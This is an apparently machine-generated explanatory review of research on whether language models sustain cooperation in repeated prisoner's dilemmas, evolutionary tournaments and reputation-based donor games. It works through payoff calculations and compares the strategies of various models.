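# Do more capable language models sustain cooperation? Evidence from repeated dilemmas and shared resources

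## The games and what they can show

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate. Countries that fish the same waters face one, and so do neighbours who want a clean lake but also want to fertilise their lawns. Game theorists have studied such situations since about 1950 through simple games played for points or money. Since 2023 researchers have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the same games. They do so partly because companies now let these models buy, negotiate and settle disputes on people's behalf, often with another model on the other side. The results of those dealings depend heavily on whether the two models can keep an arrangement going when either could profit by breaking it.

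A more capable agent might cooperate more reliably, because it foresees the harm conflict would do, or less reliably, because it sees how to gain at others' expense. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists skills that cooperation draws on, including understanding other agents and making commitments that hold, and warns that the same skills can be used to exclude or coerce. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the expectation that more capable models will cooperate less, citing recent reports that this is true of models with stronger reasoning. Interpreting the evidence requires knowing what a purely self-interested player would do in each game, since a model that defects may simply have worked out that defecting is in its own interest.

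### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known social dilemma has two players and two moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row; the story about prisoners came later, from the mathematician Albert Tucker. Each player chooses, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Most of the experiments with language models use these payoffs, with the first player's points before the second's:

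| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a one-round game, a player whose partner cooperates earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns more either way, so a player who cares only about points does not need to guess what the partner will do. Two such players end with 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

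Tewolde and colleagues ran six recent models through single-round versions of four dilemmas. All six defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they used extended reasoning. A single round therefore does little to distinguish current models.

### Repetition, and why the last round matters

When the same two players meet again, today's defection can cost something tomorrow. Let the game continue after each round with probability δ, the continuation probability, so that it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Now take a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. If both players follow it, each expects

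3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects 5 at once, and from then on both defect for 1 point a round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from cheating a trusting partner and the payoff from mutual defection. At δ = 0.9, a loyal player expects 30 points and a cheater 14. At δ = 0.25, the loyal player expects 4 and the cheater about 5.3. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by being the only one to stop. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. John Nash pointed this out about grim trigger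 in his comments on a draft of Flood and Dresher's report.

Grim trigger never cooperates again once its partner defects, even by mistake. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Generous tit-for-tat follows the same rule, except that it cooperates with a fixed probability after its partner defects.

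Tit-for-tat punishes defection more mildly than grim trigger, so it needs a longer expected future to keep a selfish partner cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, a player can cheat once, take 5, accept 0 in the next round and then return to mutual cooperation. That beats two rounds of cooperation, worth 3 + 3δ, unless δ is at least 2/3. Strict retaliation also does badly when players make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two tit-for-tat players who each slip now and then fall, over a long game, to the average they would get by choosing at random, which is 2.25 points a round with these payoffs. Forgiving some defections fixes this. The encyclopedia gives a formula for how often a player can forgive before less generous strategies profit. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula yields one defection in three (the entry's own figure of 25% does not follow from it).

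Cooperation is only one possible outcome for rational players. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every value of δ, because a player whose opponent will defect in every round can do no better than defect in every round too. The folk theorem shows that when the future counts for enough, there are also equilibria with mutual cooperation in any fraction of the rounds, from none to all. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what each expects of the other.

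Knowing which round is last removes the reason to cooperate. Suppose both players know that there will be ten rounds. In the tenth, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing done in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so both defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, also works if the players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues used a weighted coin flip after each round to decide whether their repeated games would continue.

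Philosophers and economists have long doubted that the argument describes sensible play. It requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain, and so on, and to remain certain even after a long run of cooperation that rational players would never have produced. A player who thinks the partner might follow tit-for-tat can rationally cooperate until close to the end. Similarly, people play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones until the last few rounds.

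Several of the main experiments tell the models how many rounds they will play, which affects how to interpret their cooperation. Cooperation in round three of ten may be naive, or it may be a way to get the partner to cooperate in later rounds. Cooperation in round ten cannot raise a player's score, so it is much better evidence that the model is inclined to cooperate, or that it has failed to notice the game is ending.

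### Groups and shared stocks

The standard model for more than two players is the public goods game. Suppose four players receive 10 points each and may put them into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including any who gave nothing. If everyone contributes, the pot grows from 40 to 80 and each player ends with 20. If nobody does, each keeps 10. If three contribute and one holds back, the pot grows from 30 to 60 and each player receives 15. The contributors end with 15, while the player who held back, called a free-rider, ends with 25.

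Each point given returns two points to the group but only half a point to the giver. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is greater than 1, so that contributing benefits the group, and smaller than the number of players, so that the contributor loses points. Tewolde and colleagues used a three-player version with a multiplier of 1.5. Each player ends with 1.5 points if everyone contributes fully and 1 point if no one does, while a lone free-rider gets 2.

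Repetition can support contributions here as well. If the other three players would permanently stop contributing after one held back, the earlier calculation gives a threshold of (25 − 20)/(25 − 10), or 1/3, which is lower than in the prisoner's dilemma. But a player who punishes one free-rider by no longer contributing also hurts the two others who contributed.

Much of the evidence comes from two other games. In the donor game, a simplified prisoner's dilemma, a player can give up something so that another player receives a larger benefit. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) calls this the donation game. In a common-pool resource game, many players draw on a shared stock, such as the fish in a lake, which regrows unless they take too much.

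### How a language model plays

Language models take in and produce text, so the experimenter has to describe the whole game in writing. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) converted each table of payoffs into a few sentences of rules, added the record of past rounds and asked which option the player would choose. The model replied with a single letter. The researchers put the same question to the second player, calculated the points and added the result to both records. They then sent back the longer text for the next round, and continued for ten rounds. They labelled the moves F and J so that the word "defect" would not influence the choice.

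Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, labelled the two moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". They told the model the four payoffs and that the game would last 100 rounds, and asked it to collect as many points as possible in the long run. Before each move, they also gave it a record of the last ten rounds, both players' running totals and the current round number, and it had to return an action with a reason. The partner in such an experiment may be a fixed program such as tit-for-tat, a copy of the same model (self-play) or a different model (cross-play). Researchers usually report the cooperation rate, the share of a model's decisions that are cooperative.

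Unlike a human subject, the model carries nothing from one round to the next except what the text contains, so the experimenter decides how much it remembers. Economists also pay their human subjects, whereas a model has only the instruction to value points, or its readiness to act as if it did. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, regard this as a serious complication because nobody knows what, if anything, current models want. A cooperation rate therefore always describes a model under a particular set of instructions.

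### Capability and disposition

Two models may cooperate at different rates because they differ in capability, meaning general skill at tasks, so that one understands the game better. They may also differ in disposition, the tendency to cooperate or defect at a given level of understanding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) makes the same distinction, and gives vengefulness and a habit of seeing every gain as someone else's loss as examples of dispositions that developers might train away.

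Telling the two apart is hard, because any sequence of moves could be a deliberate choice. Fontana and colleagues quizzed their models during play, asking for example what the lowest payoff in a round was, what player A did in round 5 and how many points B had. The models answered most questions correctly 80 to 100% of the time, once the researchers had added running totals to the text so that the models didn't have to do the addition. But correct answers did not settle the matter. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, soon learned to defect against a partner that always defected. When the text contained the full record of the game, however, the model gradually returned to cooperating, and did so all the time after round 50. When it could see only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues suspect that the model was biased towards the friendlier option and also had trouble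 with long texts, neither of which the cooperation rate alone would have revealed.

Akata and colleagues also tested understanding by telling GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and cooperate in every other round. GPT-4 still defected in every round, which ignorance of the partner's plans cannot explain. But this is weaker evidence of a hostile disposition than it looks, because constant defection earns the most points against a partner certain to cooperate.

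A broader comparison suggests that disposition explains much of the difference in how often models cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Their scores on games of pure coordination were fairly similar, from 0.62 to 0.85, while their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The models were not equally skilled, as scores for strategic depth, which reflect how many steps ahead a model reasons, varied more, from 0.54 to 0.90. But that difference in skill seems too small to explain a nearly fifty-fold difference in cooperation.

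A model's disposition to cooperate may have several sources. Perrault and Wilder distinguish wanting to cooperate from having the means to, such as a channel for messages or a reputation to protect, and they point out that models can want to cooperate for different reasons. A model that helps a copy of itself because it values the copy's success should keep helping when their interests clash, while one that helps only because they share a goal should stop. Both models would behave the same way in a game where their interests coincide with the copy's. Perrault and Wilder also found that changing the task's framing or the suggested role could dramatically alter a model's behaviour, so "disposition" should not suggest anything as settled as a human character.

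Capability is also hard to measure. Studies use proxies such as a model's size, its generation, its price tier (budget or frontier), and whether extended reasoning, in which the model works through the problem at length before answering, is on or off. Some use benchmark scores. These proxies can rank models differently. GPT-5 Nano belongs to a later generation than GPT-4o but is among the smallest models of its own, so a study that ranks by date will place it differently from one that ranks by size. Most proxies also mix capability with disposition, because developers who release a bigger or newer model have usually changed the training too. The cleanest comparison is between the same model with reasoning on and with it off, since the underlying network stays the same.

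## Retaliation, forgiveness and exploitation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Few repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Most have models from different developers and years play one another or simple programs, and record every move. These records show who defected first, how the other player responded and whether the two returned to cooperating, which a cooperation rate does not show.

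None of the models in the main experiments is current. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 date from 2022 and 2023, and Llama 3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku from 2024. The newest, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in 2025 and have successors. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how much models can differ, and to what the measurements mean, than to how a current model would play.

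### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

Akata and colleagues gave each player 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. A player who defected alone got 10 and the partner got nothing. In the 2025 version of their paper, five models played one another for ten rounds: GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Each model also played against three simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in the first round, then cooperated in the rest.

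The third program tested whether a model would forgive a single defection. It defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, got nothing, and then defected in every remaining round, which Akata and colleagues call unforgiving. Because the program never retaliated, GPT-4 scored more this way than it would have by forgiving. It finished with 90 points and the program with 10, whereas a player who cooperated in every round would have had 72.

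GPT-4 cooperated with a copy of itself in all ten rounds, and each copy scored 80 points. It also never defected against the program that always cooperated, though constant defection would have earned it 100 points. Grim trigger would have done the same in both cases. Claude 2 came much closer to constant defection. It defected in 90% of rounds even against the program that always cooperated. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected, so they scored zero against the program that always defected.

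Akata and colleagues point out that defection can be optimal in this setting because the models knew how many rounds there would be. Backward induction justifies GPT-4's nine defections, but a player who followed it would not have cooperated with its copy in all ten rounds, least of all in the tenth.

GPT-4 still did not forgive after most changes to the prompt. Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options and the letters that stood for them, replaced points with dollars or coins, tried two cover stories and lengthened the game. Across the different letters and currencies, the two players cooperated together in at most 10% of rounds, except in two versions with coins. But when GPT-4 was told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began cooperating again in the third round. People also forgive more readily when they know that a partner can make mistakes, which is reasonable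 because an accidental defection is a poor predictor of what the partner will do next.

In a further experiment, 195 people played ten rounds against GPT-4 without knowing whether they faced a person or a machine. One group played against the ordinary model, and the other played against a version that had to predict the person's next move before choosing its own. Joint cooperation was slightly more common with the second version, but people scored about the same against both.

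### Partners that take no notice

A partner that defects exactly once is a rather special case. Fontana and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against random partners, which cooperate with a fixed probability in every round whatever the model does. They varied that probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games of 100 rounds at each setting. All three models were out of date by the time the final version of the paper appeared in June 2025.

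Llama 2 rarely cooperated with partners that cooperated at most 40% of the time. Its cooperation rose abruptly when partners cooperated 60 to 70% of the time. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose more gradually. It cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds even with hostile partners, and did not fully cooperate even with a partner that never defected. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with every partner except the one that always cooperated, with which it cooperated almost always. None of the three models, at any setting, combined the traits that make tit-for-tat successful: not defecting first, retaliating after a defection, and then cooperating again.

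Fontana and colleagues compared the models with people using results from other researchers' experiments. When conditions discourage cooperation, most people defect throughout, whereas all three models started out cooperative and behaved more like grim trigger. With mostly cooperative partners, people tend to use tit-for-tat or grim trigger, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 came closest to cooperating unconditionally. On this basis the researchers judged Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 more cooperative than people, and Llama 3 about as cooperative. The comparison is loose because the people played against other people, who respond to what a player does, while the models played against opponents that did not respond to their moves.

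The researchers also describe Llama 3 as exploitative. Against a random partner, though, exploitation is simply the best reply. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player expects 3p points a round from cooperating, and from defecting

5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

Defecting earns 1 + p more points than cooperating, so it is the better choice at every value of p, and its advantage is largest against the partners that cooperate most often. By this standard, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 lost points when they cooperated more with a partner that would have cooperated just as often anyway. They could not know in advance that the partner would not respond to their moves, and had to infer it from earlier rounds.

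Llama 3's low cooperation rate does not prove that it was trying to exploit its partners. A player using grim trigger cooperates until its partner first defects, then defects in every later round. If the partner cooperates 90% of the time, its first defection comes after about ten rounds on average, so in a 100-round game the player cooperates only about 10% of the time without ever having defected first. A deliberate exploiter would have defected above all against the partner that always cooperated, but that was the only partner with which Llama 3 cooperated.

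### Asking for the whole strategy

A game reveals only what the players do in the situations that happen to arise. Two models that cooperate from start to finish never show how they would answer a defection. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, therefore put the situations to the models directly. Their group includes Christian Hilbe and Martin Nowak, two leading theorists of reciprocity. They asked five models what they would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, 50 times each. The options were L and R, and the prompt made no mention of cooperation. The percentages of cooperative answers were:

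| Model | First round | Both had cooperated | Only the partner had defected | Only the model had defected | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 |

All five models kept cooperating once both players were doing so, and four always answered an unprovoked defection by defecting. They differed in how they returned to cooperation afterwards. GPT-4o followed grim trigger and never cooperated again. Claude Sonnet 4 followed Forgiver, a strategy that punishes for one round and then cooperates again whatever the partner did in the meantime. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that has just earned 3 or 5 points and changes one that has earned 0 or 1. GPT-5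 fell between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift, and Llama 3.3 resembled generous tit-for-tat.

The percentages may overstate the strength of the models' inclinations. For every model except GPT-5, the researchers chose settings that make a model give its most likely answer nearly every time, so a model that leaned only slightly towards cooperation could have cooperated in 50 cases out of 50.

Forgiver shows how mild punishment can fail to deter defection. Two players who both use it earn 3 points a round. Against a constant defector, Forgiver alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That also averages 3, but the 5 comes first. If the game never ends, the order doesn't matter and Forgiver is a Nash equilibrium. If there is any chance that the game will end, the defector expects to earn more. At a continuation probability of 0.9, the defector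 expects (5 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.81), or about 31 points, against 30 for a cooperator. When Pal and colleagues analysed games with an average length of 100 rounds, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were still equilibria.

These strategies also depend on how much of the record a model is given. When told about the last two rounds instead of just one, Claude Sonnet 4 became stricter, defecting even after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) avoids this dependence by having models write complete strategies, which then play as code.

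Adding one sentence to the prompt could change a model's whole strategy. The prompt already defined the final reward as the total number of points, but when Pal and colleagues added an instruction to maximise that number, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o no longer cooperated in the first round in any of their 50 answers. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 still cooperated in all 50. When instructed to exploit the other agent, all five models defected always or almost always. When instructed to "be a saint", four of the five cooperated unconditionally.

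Models unsurprisingly obey instructions to exploit or to be saintly. The effect of the first instruction is a bigger problem, because experimenters often include something similar by default. Fontana and colleagues, for instance, asked for as many points as possible in the long run. Two research groups could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model because only one of them included such an instruction.

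### How much future is left

Pal and colleagues tested whether a known last round would lead the models to defect by having the five play real ten-round games in all 15 pairings. When told that a game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told that it would last exactly ten, four models still cooperated throughout, while GPT-5 defected in the tenth round of every game it played, but never earlier.

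GPT-5 did not need backward induction for this. The other four models either overlooked the end of the game or tended to cooperate even when it lost them points. Affonso found that 25 models also varied in how they played the end of the game, ranging from those that always defected to those that cooperated through the final round.

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), cooperation also stayed between 89 and 95% on average through round 15. The first version of the paper compared this with the prediction of constant defection, but the second withdraws the comparison because the models had not been told that round 15 was the last.

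Varying the stated chance that the game will end after each round is a finer test, and the models responded to it differently. As Pal and colleagues raised this chance from 1% to 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's cooperation in the first round fell from 98% to 20%. GPT-5 still opened with cooperation, but after exploiting its partner it returned to cooperation in 18% of answers, down from 86%. Claude Sonnet 4's answers did not change. Llama 3.3 switched to grim trigger as soon as the prompt mentioned a chance of ending, and stayed with it as the chance rose. This was defensible even at 50%, because grim trigger requires a continuation probability of at least 1/2.

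The same pattern appeared when players had to give up more points to cooperate. In these games, cooperating gave the partner 10 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the first round in 92% of answers when it had to give up 1 point and in 10% when it had to give up 9. Claude Sonnet 4 again did not change its behavior.

GPT-4 had reacted more crudely to a stated chance of ending. It defected in every round once Akata and colleagues told it that the game might end, even when the chance was very small, according to Pal and colleagues' review of earlier work. With Akata's payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the continuation probability is at least (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4, so a small chance of ending gave GPT-4 no reason to stop cooperating. In Pal and colleagues' own experiments, GPT-4o kept cooperating.

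Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, went well below the threshold. They ran seven tournaments in which language models played one another and a set of classic strategies, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They told the models the chance that a match would end after each round, showed them up to 20 past moves and asked them to maximise their total score. Each model had to write a reason before it chose. The tournaments produced 31,949 decisions by language models, with these cooperation rates:

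| Models | Chance of ending each round | Gemini | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| The same two, with a random player always present | 10% | 84.4% | 87.3% |
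| The same two and Claude 3 Haiku (95.8%) | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% |

Selfish players can sustain cooperation when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, because the continuation probability (0.9 or 0.75) is above the minimum for both grim trigger (1/2) and tit-for-tat (2/3). When the chance of ending is 75%, the continuation probability is 0.25, which is too low to sustain it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's switch to defection was therefore the equilibrium response. GPT-4o mini was also instructed to maximise its score but failed to adapt.

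The rise in GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate from 87.6 to 95.7%, however, does not necessarily mean that it became more trusting. When each round has a 75% chance of ending the match, about three in four decisions are opening moves, made before the partner has done anything to retaliate against. With a 10% chance, about one in ten is. A model that always opens with cooperation and sometimes retaliates will therefore have a higher cooperation rate in short matches, even if its strategy stays the same.

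The written reasons suggest that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini attended to different things. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a tenth of the reasons. In the sample from the 75% tournament, Gemini mentioned the length of the game in 146 of 148 reasons and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. Gemini mentioned the length and still cooperated only once in that sample, after miscalculating the expected length as 4 rounds instead of 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such errors as evidence that the written reasoning steers the choice. One miscalculation is weak evidence for that, although the choice was consistent with the mistaken estimate.

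In the long matches, each developer's newer model earned more points per move than its older one, and Gemini's cooperation rate rose by 22 percentage points at a 10% chance of ending. To that extent, greater capability went with more cooperation where cooperation was advantageous. But GPT-4o mini did not adjust its play to shorter matches any more than its predecessor had.

### Who does well in a tournament

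Payne and Alloui-Cros also let successful players increase in number. Their main tournaments ran for five phases and began with 24 players, two copies each of the two language models and ten classic strategies. After each phase, they multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, rounded the result, and adjusted the total back to 24.

In the 75% tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 2 copies to 16. The other 8 places went to a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. The two models' average scores over the whole tournament were close, at 2.21 points a move for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4o mini's average comes only from the first two phases, when there were still plenty of cooperators. By the end Gemini had nobody left to exploit, and the surviving players could expect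 little more than 1 point a move from one another, about a third of what two cooperators earn.

Cooperators did better in longer matches. When the chance of ending was 10%, GPT-4o mini gained a copy and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. The largest gain, from 2 copies to 7, went to a program that estimates which simple strategy its partner is using and plays the best reply. When the chance of ending was 25%, no strategy gained or lost a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros see this as a balance point between cooperation and exploitation, but their rounding must account for some of it. Two copies become three only if a strategy scores about 12% above the average, so modest differences in score did not change the number of copies.

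Each of the seven tournaments ran only once. Most of the cooperation rates are based on hundreds or thousands of decisions, although GPT-4o mini made only 194 in the 75% tournament before it died out. The population results are less reliable, because a strategy that does well by chance in an early phase gains copies, which changes the partners that all the other strategies meet afterwards. Repeating the tournaments would show how often the same strategies win.

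Pal and colleagues also held tournaments by calculating how the strategies they had inferred would score against one another. Claude Sonnet 4 came first in 12 of 15, nearly always with Forgiver. It faced the strategies of the other four models, most of which opened with cooperation and readily continued it. Forgiver does well against such strategies because it wastes few rounds on punishment. It would have done worse against constant defectors, from whom it gets only half a point a round.

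In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested language models against 240 classic strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pairing was repeated 20 times. The models generally came to cooperate with cooperative strategies and defect against hostile ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that language models perform at least as well as the best classic strategies.

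That conclusion is hard to use because Singh and colleagues never name the models they tested, so nobody can relate the results to capability. They also emphasise how many matches the models won, a measure that favours players who do better than their partners, even if both do badly. Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match, but it won Axelrod's tournaments because Axelrod ranked players by total points.

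Singh and colleagues also tested ten people and their best model against a partner that changed strategy halfway through. They report in the abstract that the models adapted as fast as people or faster, but in their list of contributions that the models adapted worse. In their results table, the model needed 3.7 rounds to recover and people needed 5.4. The same table lists a payoff of 4.25 for a model that cooperated 81% of the time against partners with a fixed strategy. If that means points per round, it is impossible, since such a player could average at most about 3.4. The size of the field is a strength, but the results need to be reported more clearly before they can support firm conclusions.

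### Measuring forgiveness and exploitation

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe each model's style with four conditional probabilities. They count how often the model cooperated after both players had cooperated, after only the partner had defected, after only the model had defected, and after both had defected. Pal and colleagues asked about the same four situations, but Payne and Alloui-Cros took their figures from actual play. In the tournament with three language models, the figures were:

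| Model | Both had cooperated | Only the partner had defected | Only the model had defected | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |

The three models behaved almost identically while cooperation lasted, but very differently after a defection. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, cooperating again in 62.6% of the cases in which its partner had just exploited it. With these payoffs, a generous tit-for-tat player can safely forgive only one defection in three. If Claude 3 Haiku kept to the probabilities in the table, it would cooperate with a constant defector in about 51% of rounds. The defector would earn about 3.06 points a round, slightly more than the 3 points available from cooperating, so the model would barely deter defection. It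 still grew from four copies to five in this tournament, while GPT-4o mini fell to three and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to six. The random player soon died out, and the remaining players seldom defected.

In practice, Claude 3 Haiku might have stopped forgiving a partner that defected every time, since it could see up to 20 past moves. Pal and colleagues point out that these probabilities summarise what a model did across many matches and are not rules it follows. For example, after being exploited, GPT-4o mini cooperated 15.5% of the time in the ordinary 10% tournament and 47.3% of the time in the one with three language models. The two tournaments had the same prompt and chance of ending, but a different mix of partners.

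Researchers also use the word "forgiving" in different ways. A forgiveness rate is the share of cases in which a model cooperates right after its partner defected. It combines rounds in which the model had cooperated with rounds in which it had defected as well. Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated after the first kind of round and always did after the second, so it is unforgiving on one measure and completely forgiving on the other. Akata and colleagues instead called GPT-4 unforgiving because it kept defecting after its partner had returned to cooperation.

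"Exploitative" is just as hard to define. A natural measure is how seldom a model returns to cooperation after it has defected against a cooperating partner, but this doesn't separate exploitation from prolonged retaliation. GPT-4 would count as thoroughly exploitative by that measure because it earned 10 points by defecting against a cooperating partner nine times in a row, even though the partner had defected first. Separating the two requires checking who defected first, and Fontana and colleagues did this with a separate score for not being the first to defect.

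Refusing to forgive raises a player's score when the partner would defect again anyway, or would accept punishment without retaliating. It lowers the score when the defection was a mistake, because two players who could have earned 3 points a round then earn 1 for the rest of the match. Exploitation raises the score against partners that do not respond to it, and in matches likely to end before they can. In long matches, the result depends on the partner's strategy. With a 10% chance of the match ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 37.7 points a match against win-stay, lose-shift, which can return to cooperation after a defection, and 21.9 against grim trigger, which cannot. Each average comes from only 20 matches of random length, so luck may explain part of the gap, but a model that occasionally tries defecting should still lose the most against grim trigger.

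## Donor games: cooperation through reputation

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects has to face the same partner again. In the donor game, the experimenter pairs players with new partners each round and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or can keep everything. Because the partners then change, the recipient can neither return a favour nor take revenge. A selfish donor has a reason to give only if other players will hear about it and treat generous players better. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity. Online marketplaces rely on it when they show buyers a seller's past reviews.

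### Who deserves help

Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund proposed a simple rule in 1998. Each player has an image score, which rises when the player gives and falls when the player refuses, and donors help anyone whose score is high enough. A gift costs the donor c now. It brings in b later only if a future donor knows the score, which happens with probability q. Image scoring therefore holds off players who never give when

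qb > c.

If recipients get twice what donors give up, donors must know the score more than half the time. If recipients get only one and a half times as much, donors must know it more than two thirds of the time.

The rule works less well when some players never punish. As long as everyone is giving, a player who gives to everybody regardless of score does exactly as well as an image scorer. Nothing then stops these indiscriminate givers from spreading, and once they are common, players who never give can exploit them. Theorists call indiscriminate givers second-order free riders because they leave the punishing to others.

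*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that image scoring lowers a donor's score for any refusal to help, whether the recipient is a known free rider or a generous stranger. A donor who punishes free riders may therefore lose help later.

The remedy is to consider whom the donor refused. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight norms, now called the leading eight, that keep cooperation stable even when players make mistakes. Under all eight, a donor in good standing should refuse to help a recipient in bad standing, and the donor stays in good standing because the refusal counts as justified punishment.

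Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, simulated populations of 100 players under several norms. The four below all approve of helping a recipient in good standing and condemn refusing one. They differ when the recipient has a bad name:

| Norm | Donor who helps a bad recipient | Donor who refuses a bad recipient | Cooperation index |
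|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

The index is the average level of cooperation when a gift is worth five times its cost and everyone shares the same opinion of each player. Stern judging depends heavily on that agreement. Two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about whether the donor was right to refuse, so their disagreement spreads to the donor. When Pires and colleagues let players hold private opinions, a norm close to stern judging produced almost no cooperation, while norms close to image scoring produced a moderate amount.

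### Twelve agents, ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, asked whether language models would develop cooperative norms on their own. They built societies of 12 agents, all running the same model, and gave each agent 10 units of a resource. Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy, then played 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. A donor could give up any amount, and the recipient received twice that amount.

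Donors saw what share of resources the recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for at most three rounds. This is about the least information that allows justified punishment, because if A gave B almost nothing, the donor can check whether B had given C just as little.

After the 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived and six new agents replaced the rest. The new agents received the survivors' strategies and scores as advice and were told to modify it into strategies of their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for 10 generations, five times for each of three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Recipients in the last round finish richer than donors, so the researchers ran each generation's game twice, letting every agent finish once as a recipient, and ranked the agents by their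 average score across the two games.

The agents did not know how many rounds there would be, which prevents backward induction. Vallinder and Hughes also say that no agent met a former partner, but this cannot be right for 12 rounds. Because everyone alternates roles, the six agents who give in odd rounds only meet the six who give in even rounds, so each agent has just six possible partners. The repeat meetings probably mattered little, since donors had no record of past meetings beyond the short chain.

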